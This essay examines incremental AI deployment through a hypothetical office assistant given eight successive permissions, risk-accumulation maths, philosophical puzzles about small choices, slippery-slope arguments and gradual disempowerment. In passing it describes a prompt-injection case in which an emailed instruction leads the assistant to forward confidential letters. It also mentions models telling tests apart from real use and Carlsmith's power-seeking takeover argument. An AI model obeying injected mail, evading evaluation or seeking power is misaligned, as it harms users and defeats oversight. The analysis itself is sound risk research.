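# Gradual AI deployment without a single go or no-go decision

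## Access, autonomy and integration: the steps by which AI is deployed

Incremental deployment means putting an AI system into use in many small steps, by giving more people access, letting it do more without asking, and connecting it to more software and organisations. The term applies whether or not anyone planned the steps. The opposite is a go or no-go decision, in which someone with the authority to decide makes a single, explicit choice about whether to proceed, as when a drug regulator decides whether to license a medicine. AI systems are usually deployed incrementally. Some people think this is dangerous because risk can build up without anyone deciding to accept the total. Others think it is the best protection available because small steps let developers find out what is unsafe.

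### Basic terms

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model plus everything around it, such as a chat window, filters and access to the web. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best models of its day. An AI agent is a system that can work through a complex task, use tools and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files or taking actions on the web.

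Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that users can then run and modify the model without restriction. In internal deployment, or internal use, a company instead makes a system available only to itself. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, partly because these systems could take over the work of the company's own researchers, its scarcest labour.

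A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which capabilities require which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of such documents by the testing organisation METR, lists among their contents the conditions under which a company will stop deploying a model and a timetable for testing it, such as during training and before and after deployment. Such a timetable works only if people can agree on when deployment happens.

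### Three scales

Access means who can use a system and on what terms. It differs from release because a developer can publish a system in full while many of the people it affects lack the equipment or skill to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) therefore treats access as a separate question, and notes that who can use a system, and how many people can, changes the problem of managing harmful use.

Autonomy is how much a system may do without a person approving each action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides it into five levels according to what remains for the user to do. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who directs everything. At the next, a collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. At the third, the agent takes the lead and asks the user, as a consultant, for expertise and preferences. At the fourth, the agent contacts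 the user, as an approver, only in specified risky cases. At the highest, the user is an observer, who can only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a firm's own agents by risk, adopts these five levels. It traces graded automation back to before modern AI, to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work.

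Feng and colleagues treat a system's autonomy as a choice made by its designers, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only run a calculator has a great deal if it works through calculations in the background all day with no one watching.

Integration is how far other software, organisations and infrastructure connect to a system and rely on it. It includes the tools the system can access and how much others depend on it. Dependence can grow without anyone changing a setting. For example, a team that has let an assistant keep its calendar for a year may no longer have any other calendar.

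A system can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. A free chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users but only be able to answer them, while a research system inside an AI company may have a few dozen users and be able to do far more. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), developers can give such a system read access to private code, the ability to launch training runs, and links to other AI systems.

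### An office assistant in eight steps

A hypothetical firm of 2,000 people licenses a frontier model from its developer and sets it up as an office assistant. Over two years, the firm extends the assistant eight times.

| Step | What the firm changes | Scale that moves most | The case for it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trial group | Forty employees get a chat window for drafts and summaries | Access | Only a trial can show whether the tool is any use |
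| 2. All staff | Everyone gets the same window | Access | The trial went well and the others want it too |
| 3. Web search | The assistant looks things up before it answers | Integration | Its answers were out of date |
| 4. Reading mail | It can open the user's mailbox | Integration | Staff were already pasting messages into the window |
| 5. Sending mail with approval | It writes replies, and the employee approves each one | Integration | A person still sees every word |
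| 6. Sending without approval | It answers routine mail alone and asks about the rest | Autonomy | Staff had been approving nearly every draft unchanged |
| 7. Payments | It pays invoices up to a fixed sum | Integration and autonomy | The sums are small and an accountant checks them monthly |
| 8. Running other agents | It hands parts of a job to other AI agents and collects the results | Integration and autonomy | Specialised agents do those parts better |

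Each of these steps takes little to approve, perhaps a licence or a tick on a settings page, but its effect may be large. At step 5 the assistant is still near the bottom of Feng and colleagues' ladder, because it does nothing until the employee agrees. One changed setting at step 6 moves it up to their "approver" level, which requires much less than approval of every message. Step 8 loosens human oversight further, which is easy to miss because Feng and colleagues count whoever issues a request as the "user", whether human or AI. An agent further down the chain can therefore get its user's approval without any person seeing the question.

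Some steps also cause changes along a scale that nobody was considering. Step 4, which looks like a matter of integration, also lets anyone who can email an employee put text in front of the assistant.

When the firm deployed the AI depends on the definition of deployment. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines it as putting a system into operational use and making it available to users in real-world settings, which happened at step 1, when forty people had a chat window. Managers who distinguish a pilot from a deployment would say step 2, and the firm's accountant might say step 7. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when firms should commit to AI, advises managers to set the observable condition that turns a pilot into a deployment, since without such a rule a pilot can run on as a permanent expense. Kwon and Casper report that statutes in California and New York define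 deploying as making a frontier model available to a third party. The developer did that when it licensed the model, before step 1, and none of the eight extensions is a deployment in this sense.

The firm has a chatbot at step 1 and clearly has an agent by step 8, but the people who approved the steps in between were approving new features for a system they already had.

This can happen even when firms are careful. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a guide to using AI in firms, recommends much the same order, with firms getting data access, security and governance right while the system only assists, then proving the controls where less is at stake before extending autonomy.

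The moment of deployment is even harder to identify inside an AI company, because internal use has no release date and no customers who need a stable version. A model may go from an experiment to something the company relies on through what Kwon and Casper call a "continuous expansion of use cases, permissions, and integration depth". The Californian and New York statutes cover internal use and require developers to review their risk assessments when they decide to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither statute defines that word.

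### The picture of a single decision

In the contrasting picture, a company builds and tests a system, and its leaders look at the results and decide once whether to deploy it. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, worked out this picture in some detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The work examines the argument that by 2070 people will build AI systems able to plan and to understand what power would do for them, that some of these systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, and that humanity will permanently lose control as a result. Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10 per cent. Section 5 addresses the obvious objection that nobody would deploy such a system.

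He defines deployment as the point at which a system leaves the laboratory or test environment for a position of "real-world influence", which includes influence through people who follow its instructions. He concedes that this "isn't always a discrete point" and can be an ongoing process, in which many decisions each give the system somewhat more influence. His example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which some people could use before others, through an interface that the company still controlled. For simplicity, he still treats deployment as a discrete point, like the launch of a product.

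Carlsmith also simplifies the deployment decision. A group at a laboratory, company or government must choose between deploying a system and doing something else, such as testing it more, retraining it or scrapping it. He stipulates that the system will seek power in unintended ways once deployed, though the group may not know this. Their choice depends on what they believe about the system and which costs and benefits they care about. Their beliefs depend on how hard they looked for evidence, how closely the tests resembled real use, and whether the system deceived its testers. Profit, prestige, the good the system might do and fear of a competitor encourage deployment, while legal liability, damage to reputation and possible harm to themselves and others discourage it. He notes that real decision-makers would disagree among themselves, but again treats them as one for simplicity.

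Carlsmith nowhere claims that a series of acceptable steps hides its combined effect from the people who take them, though two passages in section 5 could be mistaken for that argument. The first says that small risks can accumulate over time and across many actors, so that many systems together produce a catastrophe that no single deployment caused. This passage concerns the risk from separate systems, each with its own deployment, rather than one system that its owners extend bit by bit. The second is a thought experiment about chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than humans. The scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them for solving problems. Because the chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for their users, people find it harder and harder not to give them influence outside the laboratory, and as the uses multiply, the chimpanzees meet situations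 in which seizing power would benefit them. This does describe widening use, but the danger comes from the new situations and the strength of the temptation.

### Why there may be no single decision

His two simplifications help to separate three things that are easy to run together.

Suppose one manager at the imaginary firm approves all eight extensions and knows exactly how much would be too much. If each step is small, she may still never be asked to choose directly between a chat window for forty people and a system that spends money and directs other agents.

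Many different actors may make the deployment decisions. Suppose ten thousand firms connect the same model to their payment systems in the same week. For each of these downstream integrators (companies that build on a model someone else made), the step is large and a board may have voted on it, but nobody decides on the ten thousand connections as a whole. Carlsmith returns to this difficulty after his simplified account, arguing that the more actors can build such systems, the more likely it is that some of them will be overconfident or reckless.

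The dangerous level may also be unknown, even to a single board that votes once on a single large release. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before deployment. The board would then make a go or no-go decision without knowingly accepting the danger. Carlsmith assumes that decision-makers act together at a single moment, but they too may get it wrong because they do not know what they have built.

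These conditions often occur together, but fixing one can leave the others in place. For example, a yearly review of everything the assistant is now allowed to do would let the manager consider the whole choice at once, but it would do nothing about the ten thousand firms.

### Two claims about gradual deployment

One claim is that gradualism teaches. Each small extension exposes a system to real use while the harm it can do is still limited, so faults come to light and developers can correct them before the next extension. OpenAI acted on this idea in 2019, when it released the weights of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, weaker versions first. The purpose of such an approach, as the forum post *staged release* describes it, is to use the intervals to notice problems and either fix them or let them inform the full release. (Iterative deployment is the name for a standing policy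 of this kind, in which a developer releases successive systems early in order to learn from their use.)

The claim extends to society at large. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the blog AI Futures Notes, says that withholding models from the public seems good for preventing misuse in the near term, but that a later jump in what the public can use might leave society less prepared than steady improvement would. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, expects that if progress is gradual, people will notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic and will have time to work on it. Carlsmith thinks relying on this is overoptimistic, because people may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and more capable systems may be better at avoiding detection. The claim holds only if harm first appears on a small scale, someone understands what it means,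 and there is time to act.

The rival claim is that gradualism makes the threshold hard to notice. People judge each extension against the state of affairs just before it, so the difference always looks small. If the whole becomes unacceptable at some level, that level lies between two steps that look much alike, and the organisation can pass it without anyone agreeing to it. The claim holds only if the total matters beyond the separate steps and nobody compares the present state with a fixed reference. Kwon and Casper give an example from internal use. A company assesses a system in January. Throughout February it trains the system further every day, adds tools and changes the workflows around it. By March the system may be able to do substantially more than it could when assessed. Yet under the Californian and New York statutes, the company uses its own criteria to decide which changes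 require a new disclosure, and each change may have been too minor to count.

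## How steps that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable risk

The case against gradual deployment rests on four premises.

1. Each step passes the test that the organisation applies to it.
2. The people who apply the test consider one step at a time.
3. Risk adds up across the steps, or crosses a threshold somewhere along them.
4. No one tests the total.
5. Therefore, an organisation can arrive at an unacceptable total without taking any step that failed its test.

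The conclusion is only that acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable risk. How often they do depends on how often all four premises are true together, and each of them can be false.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose the firm with the office assistant asks whether each of its eight extensions does more good than harm, given everything already in place, and always answers correctly. The difference in value between the final state and the starting state is the sum of the eight changes, so if none of them is a loss, the total cannot be a loss. A sequence that leaves things worse than at the start must therefore include at least one extension that this test would have rejected.

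The argument therefore depends on a weaker test. For example, a firm may approve any step whose chance of a serious breach is below a ceiling, without ever adding up the chances. It may count harms it cannot measure as zero, or leave out harm to outsiders, such as the customers whose letters are in the mailbox. Even if the firm compares good and harm perfectly and every step is worth its risk, the steps together can still exceed an absolute limit on total risk, such as a limit on the chance of a disaster that no convenience could justify.

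Premise 2 is likely to be true when different people approve different steps, for example if the IT department decides about mailboxes and the finance department about payments. It is false if whoever approves a step considers what the assistant can already do and how the new permission would combine with that.

Premise 4 is the easiest to make false, at least inside one organisation, where a yearly review of all the assistant's permissions would be enough. But the review needs a standard for judging the permissions as a whole, and a firm that has a rule for each step may not have one.

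### Independent risks, hidden thresholds and interactions

Premise 3 covers three different ways in which risk can build up. In the simplest, every step carries its own chance of a serious accident, independent of the others. If the chance at each step is p, the chance of getting through one step safely is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n steps safely is that figure multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one accident is:

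1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of a hundred steps carries an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. If each step carries a 1 per cent chance, the overall risk is about 63 per cent. To keep the overall risk to 1 per cent, a board would have to hold each step to about 0.01 per cent. That is very hard to establish by testing, because testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure is below 0.01 per cent.

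In practice, the risks of different steps are often not independent. If each of a hundred steps has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an accident, the total risk depends on how those accidents are related. When they all depend on the same hidden fault, so that either every step causes an accident or none does, the total risk is only 0.1 per cent. When no two of the accidents could happen together, it is 10 per cent, the highest total possible with those individual risks.

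The formula also counts the risk of each step only once, although a permission continues to carry risk for as long as it stays in force. If eight permissions each carry an independent 0.1 per cent chance of an accident per month, there are 96 such chances in a year, and the probability of at least one accident is about 9 per cent, even if the firm grants nothing new.

Small steps are not inherently worse than one large step with the same total risk. If a firm makes a hundred changes with a combined 9.5 per cent chance of an accident, it runs the same risk whether it makes them in one afternoon or one by one. Small steps may even be safer, because the firm can stop after the first accident if it notices and survives it. The disadvantage is that managers who would refuse a request to accept a 9.5 per cent risk may instead receive a hundred requests to accept a 0.1 per cent risk.

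When the threshold for harm is hidden, a series of steps can do no harm until one step causes all of it. For example, identical lorries might drive on to a bridge one after another and park there until one more brings it down. If the bridge is certain to fall by the hundredth lorry, and each lorry is equally likely to be the one that brings it down, the first has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. After fifty have parked safely, the next has a 2 per cent chance, and after ninety, a 10 per cent chance. The risk from each new lorry rises even though nothing has gone wrong. An engineer who knew the bridge's strength could compare it with the total load, but inspecting each lorry separately would not reveal the danger. A request to park sixty lorries at once would at least prompt someone to ask how much the bridge can carry.

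Two permissions can also be harmless apart and dangerous together. Suppose the office assistant can read mail but can only show its answers to the employee. A stranger can email it instructions, but it has no way to send anything back. Suppose instead that it can send mail but sees only what the employee types. Then it could send letters out, but a stranger has no way to instruct it. If it can do both, a stranger can email it an instruction to forward confidential letters, and it may comply without anyone looking. A reviewer who asks only whether the assistant writes good replies will miss this. The number of combinations also grows quickly: eight permissions make 28 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. (Interaction concerns how much harm the steps do together, which is separate from whether taking one step makes people more likely to take the next.)

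### Kahn, Quinn and Parfit on small choices

In his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", the economist Alfred Kahn described how small choices can produce an unwanted result. His example, as Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells it, was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The trains were slow and uncomfortable but the only reliable way to get there in all seasons and weather. People went by car, bus or air when they could, so the line did not earn enough to continue. The railway closed it in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters.

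Someone who drove to Ithaca on a fine day was only choosing how to travel that day. He may also have wanted a train to be available in bad weather, but ticket sales did not measure that. Kahn's case does include one large decision, to close the line, but the railway based it on revenue that reflected only travellers' small decisions. The commuters' dismay does not prove that they would have paid enough to keep the line open.

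According to Living Economics, a website that summarises Kahn's essay, the remedy is to offer people the full range of alternatives in "a big discrete bundle". For the office assistant, this would mean asking the firm at step 1 whether it wanted everything up to step 8. The website adds that only governments can offer voters such large choices, but that they often fail to because of special interests or lack of foresight.

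In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a single person who makes every choice himself and knows where the choices lead. As described on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2011), a man wears a device with 1,001 settings, each of which passes slightly more electric current through his body than the one before. He cannot tell adjacent settings apart, but some of the high settings are excruciating. Once a week he can compare all the settings, and must then return to his own and decide whether to move up by one in exchange for money. He can never move back down.

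Each week, moving up seems worthwhile, because he gets the money and feels no difference. He therefore prefers each setting to the one below it. But if he always moves up, he reaches setting 1,000 in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to setting 0. Adding up the value of the steps would protect the firm with the office assistant, but it does not protect him, because no consistent ranking of the settings fits all these preferences.

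Quinn thought that most people are like the self-torturer in some way. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his examples, such as eating one more bite of food and the link between puffs of smoke and lung cancer. Quinn's solution is for the self-torturer to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. But when he gets there, one more step will still look better, and under the usual theory of rational choice, it is irrational to give up something he prefers on the whole. White's *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015) examines several approaches, including one about when it is rational to revise an earlier intention.

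In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case, the "harmless torturers", in which many people each take one step. In the version Julia Nefsky gives in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a thousand torturers share one victim, and each turns a dial up by one notch. No single notch seems to change what the victim feels, but together they cause excruciating pain. Each torturer can claim that the victim would have been in just as much pain without him.

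Parfit proposed that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. But this does not explain why the act of a torturer who made no difference belongs to the set. Nefsky recounts that Parfit tried to determine whose acts belong by adding further principles, but later admitted that these principles excluded the acts he was trying to include.

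### Whether some step must make the difference

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Shelly Kagan, 2011) argues that a torture machine cannot go from painless at setting 0 to agonizing at setting 1,000 if each setting feels exactly like the one before. At setting 0, the victim says he is not in pain. If setting 1 feels exactly the same, he must say so there too, and so on up to setting 1,000. But at setting 1,000 he is in agony and says he is in pain, so at least one setting must feel different from the one before. The difference may be tiny. For example, the victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

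Kagan adds that the victim may not notice the difference between two neighbouring settings when he compares them directly. Settings 66 and 67 may seem alike until he compares each with setting 0, where there is no current, and finds that only 67 feels different. In deployment, someone who compares each version of an assistant only with the previous version may likewise miss a change that would show up against the original chat window.

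Kagan concludes that every such case involves a trigger. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Twenty-four purchases make no difference, but the twenty-fifth causes the butcher to order another crate. A customer who does not know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is the suffering of one chicken. In general, if n acts together do harm B and good g, each has an expected harm of B/n and an expected good of g/n. If B is greater than g, each act is expected to do more harm than good, even though most of them turn out to do no harm. By the same reasoning, a firm that does not know where the threshold lies should include a share of the possible disaster in the expected harm of each extension.

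Nefsky replied that some cases may have no trigger. Philosophy, et cetera (2013) quotes her discussion of a village that overfishes, where there may be no sharp boundary between a fish population that can replenish itself and one that cannot. Richard Chappell, the blog's author, answers that the harm in such a case may be graded, with each fish taken making things slightly worse. In a later post, Philosophy, et cetera (2021), he argues that some increase in the catch still makes the difference, even if luck and changing circumstances make the critical number unknowable.

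Another of Nefsky's objections applies even where there is a trigger. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, argues that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and that for others the chance is so small that for practical purposes they will not. She cites the philosopher Mark Budolfson, whose *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) argues against Kagan's appeal to expected consequences. Philosophy, et cetera's *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains that someone who knows about buffers in a supply chain may be much more confident that one purchase is far from the threshold than the average would justify. Kagan accepts that special knowledge can matter. If a customer knows that hers will be the 67th purchase of the day, and that only multiples of 25 trigger an order, the expected harm is zero.

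Buffers are more reassuring for a single shopper than for a firm that keeps extending the same system, because each extension can use up some of the buffer. If the sequence ends beyond the threshold, at least one of the later steps must have been close to it. Buffers may still explain why a careful person would approve the early steps.

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. On climate change, she argues that people have a duty to refrain from flying and driving enough of the time, rather than on every occasion, so we have to judge their choices over time. In *The problem of collective impact*, Asker (2023) objects that this account fails to meet conditions drawn from her criticisms of other solutions.

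The argument about deployment does not depend on whether Kagan is right about imperceptible differences. If he is, a perfect assessor could have identified a step that made things worse, but the organisation may still have approved it because its own test was too coarse to detect the difference.

### When accumulation becomes catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies the idea of accumulation to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Her "decisive hypothesis" is that the danger comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over the world's resources in pursuit of its goal. Her "accumulative hypothesis" is that a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

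The path she describes begins with many AI systems causing local disruptions. These spread through parts of the economy, politics and the military, where they interact and make one another worse. As the damage accumulates, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society might have absorbed causes collapse.

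Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has weakened trust and rights, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and unrest follows. Distrust hinders efforts to restore order, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

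Her hypothesis combines interactions with a threshold, but it concerns the accumulation of damage that has already happened. A firm can give an assistant eight permissions before any damage occurs. The hypothesis therefore supports the idea that small harms can combine, but it does not show that a particular sequence of permissions is dangerous.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity going extinct or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread, but it gives little support to the idea that disruption becomes permanent. Connections can also help with recovery, since less badly hit places can send aid to the others.

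Accumulating damage leads to irreversible collapse only if something makes repair fail. Suppose 2 units of new damage arrive each month, and society repairs a tenth of all outstanding damage each month. Damage levels off at 20 units and gradually disappears if the source stops. Now suppose damage also weakens society's ability to repair, so that the monthly repair rate falls steadily from a tenth at zero damage to zero at 100 units. Damage then levels off at about 28 units, but if a shock pushes it above about 72, new damage arrives faster than society can repair it, and the total keeps growing. At 100 units repair stops, so the damage remains even if the source is removed.

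These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what has to be shown to support the accumulative hypothesis: that damage reduces the capacity for repair, and can reduce it enough to prevent recovery. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that models of such feedback are still very hard to develop and validate, and that it is uncertain how the different feedback loops interact. The argument about deployment doesn't need such a model, because a total risk can be unacceptable even if the resulting harm is recoverable. A firm might reasonably refuse a 9.5 per cent chance of leaking its customers' files, although both the firm and the customers would survive.

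## How one step makes the next one more likely

The firm might approve each of the office assistant's eight extensions for a separate reason, and the risks would still add up. On a slippery slope, taking one step also makes people more likely to take a later one that they would have refused at the start. The firm would probably have refused an employee who asked on the first day for software that pays invoices and directs other agents.

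### When a slippery slope argument is sound

The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), counts as a slippery slope any case in which a decision A, which someone might welcome, materially raises the probability that other people will later bring about B, which that person opposes. In symbols:

P(B | A) > P(B | not A)

The left side is the probability of B if A happens, and the right side is the probability of B if A does not. Someone deciding about A needs both, because the expected harm that A adds is the difference between them multiplied by the harm of B. Suppose A is worth 10 units and B would do 200 units of harm. If A raises the chance of B from 5 to 15 per cent, it adds 20 units of expected harm, which is more than A is worth. If A raises the chance from 60 to 62 per cent, it adds only 4 units, so A is worth doing even though B is much more likely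 than in the first case.

The argument is a fallacy when it treats B as inevitable, or when it gives no good reason to think that A changes the odds of B. *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) describes a fallacy as an argument that makes its conclusion only weakly probable. Long chains are often weak in this way. If each of the assistant's seven later extensions had an 80 per cent chance of following the one before, the chance of getting from the chat window to step 8 would be about 21 per cent. That chance may still justify refusing the first step if the last one is bad enough.

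Volokh argues that the people who decide later may want different things, so a majority might still be able to refuse B after A but no longer wish to. This is his answer to the common objection that people who can stop now can also stop later.

Some philosophers want a narrower definition of a slippery slope. According to *Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020), the first step must commit whoever takes it to accepting the later ones, or at least leave them no rational way to object to those steps. Otherwise, the argument is an ordinary warning about bad consequences. By that standard, few sequences of AI deployment are slippery slopes, because a firm that lets software read mail has not committed itself to letting it send mail. But someone deciding whether to allow the first step still needs to know how likely the later ones are.

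### Volokh's mechanisms

Volokh wanted to illustrate his mechanisms with real slippery slopes, but found it generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another. England, New York City and Australia all confiscated some guns after requiring owners to register them. Registration probably made confiscation easier, but the governments might have confiscated the guns anyway. Similarly, a later step in AI deployment might have happened without the earlier one.

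One step can make the next more likely by lowering its cost. Volokh imagines a vote on putting police cameras on street lamps. Twenty per cent of voters oppose any cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 per cent would like both, but 30 per cent of each of the last two groups vote no because of the expense. Cameras alone therefore win with 56 per cent, while cameras with face recognition would have lost with 42 per cent. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs nothing extra, so it passes with the full 60 per cent. The first vote would have failed without the voters who wanted cameras alone, who supplied 14 of the 56 points.

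This AI deployment case is invented, so it shows only that the mechanism can work. The American Social Security number is a real case from outside AI. The government introduced it with an assurance that it would not become a national identity number, but once the system existed, it was tempting to use it for many other purposes.

A compromise can also be less popular than either extreme. Corner and colleagues cite Volokh's example of voters who would rather have no identity cards, but would prefer compulsory cards to a costly, half-compulsory scheme. An employee who has to approve every email the assistant writes may likewise prefer either writing the emails himself or letting the assistant send them without approval.

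Experience also lowers the cost of later steps. Volokh suggests that a small school voucher scheme could teach a government how to run a large one, and so win over voters who had doubted its competence. If the small scheme failed, those voters would become more sceptical. Supporters of gradual deployment want people to learn from small steps in this way, but anyone who objects to the large scheme itself would see the same learning as a slippery slope.

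A first step can also change attitudes, because people who lack the time to work out what is right take existing policy as a guide. Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracts rose from 43 to 57 per cent when interviewers said that Congress had already enacted them. He expects this effect to be strongest on complicated questions about which few people have firm views, and most decisions about releasing AI fit that description. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with the strongest version last, but the order alone does not show this effect, since OpenAI may have gone ahead because of what it learned from the weaker versions.

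Small changes may escape scrutiny. Voters and legislators have limited attention, and anyone who fights a minor measure risks looking like an extremist. They therefore tend to leave small matters to experts or to whichever side cares more. The Californian and New York AI statutes let companies judge for themselves which internal changes to disclose, so small changes to AI could escape scrutiny too. This doesn't show that any company has used that opportunity to reach a level of risk that regulators would have refused.

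A step can shift the balance of power without changing anyone's mind. In another of Volokh's examples, half of voters own guns, and 20 per cent of owners and 75 per cent of non-owners support banning handguns. The ban has 47.5 per cent support and fails. Then a costly training requirement discourages new buyers, until only 40 per cent of voters own guns. Support for the ban rises to 53 per cent, although it hasn't changed among owners or among non-owners.

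Growing industries can gain power in a similar way. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) recounts how American research spending and tax relief in the 1990s and 2000s helped build a powerful computing industry. Companies and entrepreneurs that had profited from it then funded AI developers such as OpenAI, and the current US administration sees the resulting network of firms as critical to the country's lead in AI. Each stage plausibly strengthened the interests behind the next, but we cannot tell from this history what governments would have allowed a weaker industry to do.

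Momentum depends on how strong a movement appears. Legislators do not know exactly how many votes a lobby controls, so when it loses once, some conclude that they can safely defy it again. The closest counterpart for AI also works through expectations. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that when people expect AI to take over a task, they invest less in learning to do it. Fewer people can then do the task well, which makes AI more likely to take it over. They offer this as a prediction, so there is not yet even an observed sequence of events to test.

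### How accepting one case widens a category

Psychologists have tested one link in the laboratory, where they can vary only the first step. Corner and colleagues told students about a fictional dispute over which parts of Finland should be protected from building. An area qualified if it had an "unusually high number" of large animal species. The students saw some areas that qualified and some that did not, then judged whether a new area with 179 species qualified.

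The experimenters changed only one of the qualifying areas, giving it 194 species for some students and 218 for others. Of the students who saw 194, 11 of 15 said that the new area qualified, compared with none of the 15 who saw 218. The reason may be which areas the new one most resembled. It had 179 species, 30 more than the richest area that did not qualify. When the changed area had 194 species, the new area was only 15 away from it, and so looked more like the areas that qualified. When the changed area had 218, the gap was 39, so the new area looked more like those that did not.

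Other students rated the argument that the 194- or 218-species area should not be protected because the 179-species area would be next. They found it more convincing when the first area had 194 species (an average rating of 4) than when it had 218 (2.6). Their ratings therefore matched how readily the first group of students had extended protection from one area to the next.

Later experiments in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) supported the same account. When the two ends of a slope were more alike, people were more likely to put them in the same category and found the argument stronger. People's confidence in their category judgements also predicted how strong they found the argument.

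These results also bear on a general objection to slippery slope arguments. Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, points out that the arguments rely on people being bad at keeping to distinctions. If so, people will also be bad at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, and should not use them at all. In a separate experiment in the 2006 paper, 60 students rated arguments as more convincing when the feared outcome was more likely or more harmful, as they should. But the experimenters described the likelihood to them, and it is harder to say whether people can estimate it for themselves.

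It is also unclear how far the results apply to institutions. The students had a vague standard, no stake in the decision and no colleagues to argue with. A committee that required at least 200 species would have rejected the area with 179, whatever it had accepted before. But institutions have a weakness the students lacked, because new officials may inherit accepted cases without knowing why they were accepted. There is little research to settle the matter. *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson et al., 2025) identifies only a few lines of empirical work on the psychology of slippery slopes.

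### Gradual disempowerment

In most of Volokh's examples, people could still refuse the later step. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slope on which people may lose the ability to refuse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. Each transfer of work to AI weakens both kinds of influence and so makes the next transfer harder to stop, even if no AI system seeks power.

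The economic version of this argument is the most detailed. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to labour. Most people can buy what they need because there is demand for their work. If AI does that work instead, wages no longer give people much influence over what the economy produces. Strikes and boycotts also lose their force, because employers can replace the strikers and the boycotters have little to spend. A firm that wants to keep people in charge may lose business to competitors that give AI more control.

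Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In the first, people remain comfortable through investments or state payments but lose their influence over a growing economy. In the second, they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems can use these resources more profitably. The first would be easy to miss because the usual measures of prosperity could keep rising.

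In culture, AI systems could replace people as artists and even as companions. As they produce more of what people read and watch, they could also exploit people's weaknesses to influence them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits rather than on its citizens' work has less reason to give them a voice. It may also be able to use AI to shape their opinions, making it harder for them to organise.

People might try to use one social system to repair another, for example by voting for laws that protect human jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of their gains to influence voters and lawmakers. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humans could permanently lose their influence, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

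The long stability of labour's share of income can support either side. It shows how much the economy still depends on people, but also that this dependence lasted through a century of mechanisation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex work, whereas AI may compete with them at almost every mental task. The example of pensioners can also support either side of the argument about the state. Pensioners keep their political influence after they stop working, so influence does not depend only on a person's own labour. But they live in societies that still depend on workers, and no one has seen what happens to voting rights in a society that does not.

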